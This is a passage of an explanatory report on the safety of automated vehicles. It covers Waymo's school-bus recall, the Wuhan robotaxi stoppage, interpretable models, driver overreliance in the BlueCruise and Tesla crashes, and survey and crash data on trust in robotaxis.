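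Suppose a model measures how strongly a patch of road reflects light, x, and outputs the probability p that the patch is a shallow puddle, safe to drive through. In the training data, dry road has an x of about 0 and shallow puddles have an x of about 2. Training might arrive at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(x − 1))).

The formula then gives dry road about a 5% probability of being a puddle and a shallow puddle about 95%, which is reasonable. A flooded underpass reflects more light than anything in the training data. If its x is 5, the formula gives 99.9994%, so the output is closest to certainty for a kind of road that was absent from training. Real networks combine thousands of measurements, but many end in this formula or a version of it for several categories, and a model whose only categories are "dry" and "puddle" cannot output "neither". Engineers have methods for estimating a model's uncertainty,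 but the raw output is a poor estimate of it.

Smoke seems to have caused a similar problem for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Engadget reports that Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency. Unfamiliar conditions can also make a car too cautious. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars when a power failure put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. On a grid, an agent that trained with every line in service might face a day when two are out for maintenance. It would still produce a number between 0 and 1 for each connection.

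### The Waymo school-bus repair

After a company finds a fault, it has to repair it and check whether the repair works. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard this can be.

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, which it signals with flashing red lights and a small stop sign that swings out from its side. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing illegally. By mid-January 2026, the school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo robotaxis since the start of the school year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

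Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Yielding to buses and improving predictions are each sensible, but together they sent cars past school buses that had their stop arms out. Engineers identified the problem in October, and Waymo sent a repair to all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles.

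Within weeks, Waymo's engineers had found a mechanism they could describe in plain words, but it probably accounts for only some of the violations. Waymo tied 12 citations to it, while Austin alone had documented 19 violations by December. The engineers also found it while looking into "increased rates" of illegal passing, which implies that some cars had been passing buses illegally before the increase.

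Violations continued after the repair. The district's lawyers pointed to five that came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which reported that the updates were in place. The rollout lasted until 17 November, however, so some of those cars may not have had the update yet. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which are stronger evidence because they came after the rollout ended.

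*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (US National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2026) describes the January incident in detail. The empty robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

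This does not look like the fault Waymo had repaired. The repair instructed the software not to prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. An engineer could read that rule and approve of it, but reading it would not have revealed this problem. The rule works only if the system establishes that the lights are flashing, and on 12 January the software referred that question to a person, who got it wrong.

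Testing can also miss rare faults. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a car park, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour trial. Two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director told School Transportation News. If the repaired software still failed once in 1,000 encounters with a school bus, a trial of 100 encounters would have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of showing even one failure. Testers would need nearly 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance, and a car park would still not contain all the conditions of a real street. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week across the country (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Ordinary service, with children getting on and off the buses, may well be the first test large enough to detect a fault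 this rare.

People also pass school buses illegally, and Austin has issued more than 7,000 violations in all. Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, but checking that claim requires knowing how many buses each group met, not just how many violations each received. An assistant police chief for the district compared repeat violations instead, telling FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. That comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since its whole fleet counts as one offender and meets far more buses than any single motorist. Still, a motorist can change their behaviour the morning after a fine, whereas Waymo has to find the cause and release new software.

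On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays.

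### Correlated failure and the Wuhan stoppage

Robotaxis in a fleet share software, so one car's error can recur in the others, whereas police can infer little about other motorists from one who runs a stop sign. NHTSA opened its first school-bus inquiry into Waymo in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta. The agency noted that Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had very likely happened already.

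Failures are correlated when one makes others more likely, usually because they share a cause. Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on a given evening. If the faults are independent, one car breaks down every two evenings on average, and 100 breaking down together is practically impossible. If the only fault is instead a shared one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping the whole fleet, the average number of breakdowns is the same, but about once every three years all 500 cars stop at once. A passenger is equally likely to get stuck in either case, but the shared fault is much harder for the city to handle, because a crew that can fetch one car cannot fetch 500.

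On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out because they were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Local media reported that some people were stuck for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. One passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Police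 reported no injuries.

凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" rule telling them to stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions. If this account is right, the rule was readable, and the neural networks that steer the cars may not have made any mistake. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) cites a Chinese media analysis that found a flaw in the rule. Stopping may be the right response for one car, but dozens of cars stopping together endanger the city's traffic. Engineers who examined one car at a time could easily miss this danger.

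Secrecy kept the public from understanding the Wuhan stoppage. Almost four months later, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Regulators had responded to the stoppage by suspending new licences for driverless vehicles nationwide, including for companies whose cars had kept running. They resumed issuing them after an industry-wide safety review, and Apollo Go was back in three Wuhan districts by early August. A draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection using onboard systems.

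Many devices acting at the same time can strain a power grid even when none of them is faulty. If 100,000 home chargers run the same software and all start when the price falls, each drawing 7 kilowatts, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. The random delay described earlier prevents this by making individual chargers less predictable.

Shared software also has an advantage, since Waymo could update its whole affected fleet in 12 days, and nobody can retrain thousands of motorists that fast. But shared software limits what people can learn from experience. Someone who has taken fifty uneventful robotaxi rides has good evidence about how robotaxis perform on an ordinary evening, but almost none about a fault that stops the entire fleet once in three years.

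### The case for interpretable models

One answer to these problems is to stop using opaque models where mistakes are serious. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An interpretable model is one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules.

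Rudin criticizes the common practice of keeping a black-box model and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argues that the explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

Rudin also disputes the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, simple models often do as well as complicated ones. In criminal justice, for example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

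Rudin's proposal applies only where an interpretable model performs as well as an opaque one, and the usual reply is that no such model exists for perception. A camera image of two million pixels, with three colour values each, contains six million numbers, and none of them means anything alone. The same pixel may show a coat in one frame and a wall in the next. Engineers have not managed to write a list of rules that finds pedestrians in such images as reliably as a neural network does. The proposal therefore would not change how today's robotaxis process camera images.

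Rudin argues that interpretable models can work for images too, and points to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. Such a network might identify a bird because its head resembles that of a particular bird in the training set. A person can look at the two heads and judge the comparison. But a neural network still calculates the resemblance, and a person can't readily tell from its weights why two patches count as alike. Identifying a bird in a photograph is also much easier than tracking a half-hidden child from a moving car.

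A readable system may be the better choice even if it performs somewhat worse. Suppose an opaque system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and a readable one misses two. If engineers can see that the readable system's misses all occur in heavy rain, the company can keep its cars parked in heavy rain, and the system will then miss nobody. Knowing where a system fails can be more useful than a lower failure rate, provided that someone can act on the knowledge. If the misses occurred in all kinds of weather, the company would do better with the opaque system.

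Rudin's argument is stronger for grids than for cars. Line loadings and voltages are meaningful measurements, and engineers already have equations that predict the effect of opening or closing a switch. The slow part is searching through possible layouts. An opaque model can do that while a conventional simulator checks each proposal, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the model alone. A car's perception system has no equivalent check, because no equations determine whether a shape in the dusk is a cyclist.

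## Drivers who trust the vehicle too much

A Level 2 car depends on its driver to notice what it misses, but people tend to watch the road less as they come to trust the car.

Crash investigators often call the problem overreliance, a word that covers several different things. Suppose a Level 2 car is approaching a stopped van at 70 mph and the driver does nothing. A driver who overtrusts the car wrongly believes that it will brake for the van. A complacent driver has stopped checking because the car usually performs well. A driver with automation bias lets the car's output replace their own judgement, and might take the absence of a warning as proof that the road is clear. A distracted driver is paying attention to something else, such as a phone, which also causes crashes in cars with no automation. A driver who deliberately misuses the car knowingly breaks the rules. Some Tesla owners,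 for example, have fooled the cabin camera with plastic doll heads, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

Several of these can be true of the same driver, but they need different remedies. A camera may detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but it can't detect that a driver sees the van and expects the car to brake. Victor and colleagues documented this mistaken expectation in 2018, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A driver who cheats the camera may not overtrust the car, since some people know about a risk and take it anyway.

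### Why attention fades

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens when engineers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to a person. That person must still step in when something unusual happens, which is the hardest part of the job, but no longer gets the everyday practice that would prepare them for it. Designers also bring in the machine because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check its work. Bainbridge added that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little is happening.

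Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators can lose skills over years. A few months of Level 2 driving probably won't make anyone forget how to brake, but drivers lose awareness much faster than skill. Someone who looks away for a few seconds no longer knows what the traffic ahead is doing. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision just as drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, and none crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often. All of them were driving manually, so automation did not cause the delay.

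People also miss hazards more often when hazards are rare. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) briefly showed people road scenes, 1% of which contained a hazard. The viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. In an earlier experiment, half of the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers could reach 80% accuracy with clips lasting less than half a second. Supervising a good Level 2 system is something like the 1% experiment, but with far rarer hazards.

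### What trouble-free miles teach

Suppose a Level 2 system would crash once every 10,000 miles on average if the driver didn't step in. If these failures occur independently, about 74% of drivers (e^(−3,000/10,000)) will have only seen the system work after 3,000 miles.

Those 3,000 miles are weaker evidence than they seem. A driver might at first think it equally likely that the car needs the driver to intervene, on average, every 10,000 miles or every million miles. The worse car has a 74.1% chance of going 3,000 miles without trouble, and the better car has a 99.7% chance. After 3,000 trouble-free miles, the driver should therefore put the probability of having the better car at 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.741), or about 57%, which is too small a rise from 50% to justify looking at a phone.

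This is why people often claim that drivers supervise a better system less well. That is plausible, but the better system would not necessarily cause more crashes. If drivers of a poor system have to intervene every 1,000 miles, and see failures so often that they miss only 5% of them, they will crash 50 times per million miles. The table shows how inattentive the drivers of better systems would have to be to crash as often.

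| Average miles between rescues | Chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 miles | Rescues needed per million miles | Share drivers would have to miss to have 50 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 100 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 10 | Not possible |

If the system becomes ten times better, its drivers must become ten times worse at catching its failures to cancel out the improvement. Once it needs a driver to intervene only every 100,000 miles, there would be at most 10 crashes per million miles even if every driver slept. In the two laboratory experiments, hazards became 50 times rarer, while the share that viewers missed rose less than threefold, from about 20% to 57%. This comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways, and their viewers were at least trying to spot hazards. Still, it suggests that a safer system can have fewer crashes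 even if its drivers are less attentive. The exception would be a system just good enough that its drivers stop watching altogether.

Field research supports the part of the claim about supervision. Reagan and colleagues (2025), in a study that the NTSB cites, compared earlier and later Level 2 systems from the same carmaker. Drivers spent considerably more time on other activities with the later systems, which could steer for longer without a break.

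Mueller and colleagues (2025) recorded everyday driving with a Level 2 system that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and checked by sensing the turning force on it. Drivers received an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. This kind of sensor can miss hands resting lightly on the wheel, so some warnings may have been false. Even so, warnings this frequent suggest that many people don't follow the manual's instructions when driving these cars.

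### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart, killing three people in total. The NTSB published its investigation of both crashes in 2026.

On 24 February, the first Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. On 3 March, the second Ford hit a Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota. According to the police, the Toyota had broken down and the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver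 braked or steered before the impact.

The San Antonio driver had plenty of time to react. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver further ahead had already changed lanes to avoid it. The Philadelphia driver had at most 5 seconds, and perhaps less because a car in front had swerved around the stopped vehicles at the last moment. Driving at the speed limit would have given the Philadelphia driver nearly 8 seconds.

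Neither car was likely to stop by itself. Ford had designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. The sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for nothing is dangerous. Emergency braking was a separate system that needed strong agreement between camera and radar. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before the impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the car would brake only at 5. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

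Ford warned owners in the manual that the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph rule. Even a driver who had read every page wouldn't have known that the car might not respond to a stopped vehicle at motorway speed.

### How the driver monitor failed

A camera on the steering column tracked each driver's eyes and head. The system alerted drivers who looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, and eventually slowed the car if they ignored further alerts.

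The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. He received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last 5 seconds he alternated between looking at the screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). He watched the road for one second in total, but no alert sounded because any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

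Under this rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds without getting an alert. They would be watching the road 4% of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel about 160 metres between glances.

In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver's eyes as on the road throughout the last 5 seconds before the crash. But a still image from 2 seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The system's camera pointed at her face from the steering column, so it did not capture objects between the wheel and the windscreen. Investigators tested this with a volunteer in the same position in a matching car, and each time the volunteer looked at a phone held there, the software recorded a look at the windscreen. The NTSB considered it likely that the driver was using her phone but could not prove it, because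 she was not calling or texting and investigators had no access to her apps.

The European New Car Assessment Programme requires a stricter monitor for its top safety rating. The monitor must alert a driver who looks away for 3 seconds. It must also detect when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets that count. It must detect a phone held at the top of the wheel as well. By the NTSB's count, the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds in roughly the last half-minute, so a monitor that met these rules would probably have given more alerts. Those alerts might not have saved anyone, because he had already received two and gone back to the screen.

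### Probable causes and recommendations

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the Ford driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. The Ford's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road also contributed. The Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas law presumes impairment, but investigators could not establish why the car had stopped.

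The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and on distraction, which it again attributed to overreliance on the automation. Speeding also contributed, as did Ford's design, which let drivers use BlueCruise without the function that ties cruising speed to the speed limit.

The evidence of overtrust is stronger for the San Antonio crash than for the Philadelphia one, although the NTSB inferred it from behaviour and never interviewed either driver. The San Antonio driver had bought the car new, driven it almost 12,000 miles and shown that he understood the system. He told Ford that he was paying attention to the road. This fits complacency well, because he knew he had to watch the road and had largely stopped doing so. The Philadelphia driver's estimated blood alcohol level was around twice the legal limit, and drunk drivers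 also hit stopped cars without automation. If she held the phone where she did to avoid alerts, as the NTSB thinks likely, that was deliberate misuse.

Opacity contributed only slightly to these crashes. An explanation of how the perception software worked would not have helped a driver who was looking at a map. Knowing about the 65 mph rule might have helped, but only if the driver remembered it at the right moment. Telling people about a system's limits also has its own problems.

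The NTSB sent out six new recommendations on 14 April 2026 and asked for replies within 90 days. In its letter to Ford, it called for driver monitors that warn about accumulated short glances away from the road and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding more tightly, since Ford's speed-limit function let drivers set a speed 20 mph above the limit. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitors in all new Level 2 cars and to close gaps in crash reporting and data recording. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 design, including maximum speeds that suit what each system can do.

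### Earlier crashes in Tempe and on Autopilot

Paid supervisors can become complacent too. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The employee had been watching a television programme on a phone. In 2019 the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor oversight of its test drivers contributed to the crash.

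NHTSA found similar inattention among ordinary Tesla drivers. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was initially alleged to be in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The time was at least 5 seconds in 59 of these crashes, and 10 seconds or more in 19 of those 59. In another set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

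These drivers had satisfied Tesla's monitoring, which at the time sensed force on the steering wheel. In a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, which the NTSB investigated in 2017, the system was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

Crash records are a biased sample, however, because they leave out every time a driver noticed the hazard and braked in time. NHTSA's figures show that many of the crashes were avoidable, but not how often drivers fail to supervise Autopilot. The agency concluded that Tesla monitored drivers weakly while letting them use the system very freely, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do. Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in December 2023 to add more prominent alerts and other controls, though it did not agree with the agency's analysis.

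### Where the Tesla investigations stand

By January 2026, Tesla had delivered the recall software to 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not show whether the repair works. NHTSA had opened an inquiry into this question in April 2024, listing 20 crashes. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and could easily reverse it.

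NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that is also Level 2. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded an investigation of crashes in fog, glare and dust to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) had reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras' visibility was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. This makes the driver's job especially hard, because a driver who expects a warning when the cameras fail may assume they are working if none comes. In July, NHTSA was still requesting information from Tesla (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

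Another investigation, begun in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA had 62 complaints by December, according to Ott in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. The agency has closed a separate investigation into a feature that lets owners move their cars remotely, because the incidents were infrequent and minor, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

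Serious crashes have continued. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was on, according to Digital Trends. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in federal records. "Engaged" means that the company reported the system as on, which does not establish that the system caused the crash.

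### Names and marketing

NHTSA partly blamed the name "Autopilot" for the gap between drivers' expectations and the car's abilities. The agency argued that the name suggests drivers are not in control, whereas other carmakers use words like "assist" or "team". "Full Self-Driving" seems even more likely to mislead, with or without "(Supervised)" after it. After Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, Tesla offered to use "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, according to Digital Trends. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, added to the confusion in December 2025 when he was asked whether drivers could text while using the system and replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

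The effect of a name on what drivers do is harder to establish. In a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more things besides driving. But the highest figure came from users of General Motors' Super Cruise rather than Autopilot. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so owners may have judged the system by how it behaved as much as by its name.

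California acted against the names anyway. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that a 2022 state law effectively bans Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also brought a case over "Autopilot", and in December 2025 an administrative judge found Tesla's marketing misleading. Tesla then dropped the term from its marketing in the state, and Claims Journal (2026) reported in February that the company had avoided a halt to its sales there.

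Marketing also came up in the Benavides case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In a pretrial opinion, the judge mentioned a 2016 Tesla video with the statement that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

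In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was still pending that summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The jury's percentage doesn't separate the effect of the advertising from that of the car's design, so the verdict is weak evidence about names in particular.

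### Whether "overreliance" blames the driver

Some people object to the word "overreliance" because it makes a design fault sound like a personal failing. They argue that a company shouldn't call a driver careless when its car steers itself for hours and accepts a fifth of a second of attention as enough. In their view, almost anyone would eventually rely too much on such a car, and its designers should have expected that.

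Carmakers and their supporters reply that drivers accept a clear duty. According to Ott, Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. In the Benavides appeal, the Washington Legal Foundation stressed in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This is a reasonable point about blame, since someone who drives drunk or takes their eyes off the road at 62 mph has done wrong, whatever the carmaker did.

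Deciding who is to blame for a crash is a poor way to decide how to prevent the next one. The NTSB traced both BlueCruise crashes to drivers' overreliance, yet it addressed all six of its new recommendations to Ford and the government. It noted that unfamiliarity with the system had not been a factor in any of its Level 2 investigations, and that instructions and warnings do little to keep drivers attentive. Since nobody can make every driver vigilant, it makes more sense for Ford to change the 0.2-second rule for every new car.

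Changing how a car steers can also help. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and then switched its own steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stayed more engaged when they could steer along with the system. Cars that allow this keep to the centre of the lane less precisely, and because drivers can feel the imperfection, they are less inclined to leave everything to the car. This only works in systems that require hands on the wheel, so it would not help drivers using BlueCruise hands-free.

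## When people trust driverless vehicles too little

A robotaxi has no driver to become complacent. Its passengers can do little once inside, so their main decision is whether to get in, and most survey respondents say they would rather not ride in one.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how well the vehicles drive, since avoiding a dangerous robotaxi isn't undertrust. Even refusing a safe one doesn't prove undertrust. Under the reliance rule given earlier, someone can have an accurate opinion of the car and still take the bus because it is cheaper, or because they would be frightened throughout a twenty-minute robotaxi ride.

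### What people tell surveys

Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car. Another 16% would be somewhat comfortable and 7% extremely or very comfortable, for a total of 23%. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a similar share. In its survey of 8,567 adults at about the same time, 24.7% said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone in an autonomous vehicle.

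In the motoring association AAA's 2025 survey, 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle and 6 in 10 said they were afraid to, according to Puma in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. The share who said they would trust it was 9% a year earlier and 15% in 2022. These changes may be partly chance, since Kelley Blue Book reports a sample of 888 adults and a margin of error of 4.4 points.

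None of these questions is about how often people think the cars crash, so the answers can't be compared directly with a crash rate. The questions are also about driverless cars in general, grouping together companies with very different records.

People can learn more about driverless vehicles without becoming more comfortable with them. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) describes a survey of 2,898 US vehicle owners in April 2026. The share who could correctly identify full automation had risen from 43% in 2024 to 58%, but an index of comfort and willingness to buy stayed at 39 out of 100. This is only weak evidence against transparency as a cure for undertrust, because people can know what "fully automated" means without knowing how well such a car drives. In the same survey, 54% reported high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food and 31%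 for transporting children. The car's ability is the same on both trips, so the answers probably reflect the stakes as well as trust.

### People who have ridden in one

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. The table includes an older JD Power survey from 2024, reported in InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis*.

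| Survey | What it counts | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power, 2024 | Confident when riding | 76% | 20% (general population) |

People choose whether to ride in driverless cars, so any greater trust among riders may not come from the ride itself. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had tried a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have tried one as people with some college education.

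Self-selection could in principle explain the whole gap. About 7% of adults have ridden, so if riding never changed anybody's mind, the survey's figures would mean that around 20% of comfortable people had tried a ride and under 3% of the others had. That difference is plausible for a new service that operates in a handful of cities. The 2024 survey offers a partial check, because it includes people who lived in robotaxi cities but had never chosen to ride. Confidence among them was 34%, still higher than in the general population. Those cities may differ in other ways, though, and only a study that questions the same people before and after a first ride could settle the matter.

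### Waymo on city streets

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made the most useful outside comparison. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

Crashes of automated and human-driven cars are hard to compare because they are reported differently. Throughout the study period (2021 to 2024), companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Across all companies, 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation on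 met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement, but only a large error would reverse it. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes. The method also favours human drivers somewhat, because their total omits crashes they failed to report. The figures for single cities are less reliable. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes.

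Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo takes its human crash rates from police records for the same counties and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes.

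IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's figure. The agreement suggests that Waymo hasn't skewed the method in its own favour. But both analyses use Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so an error in that data would distort both.

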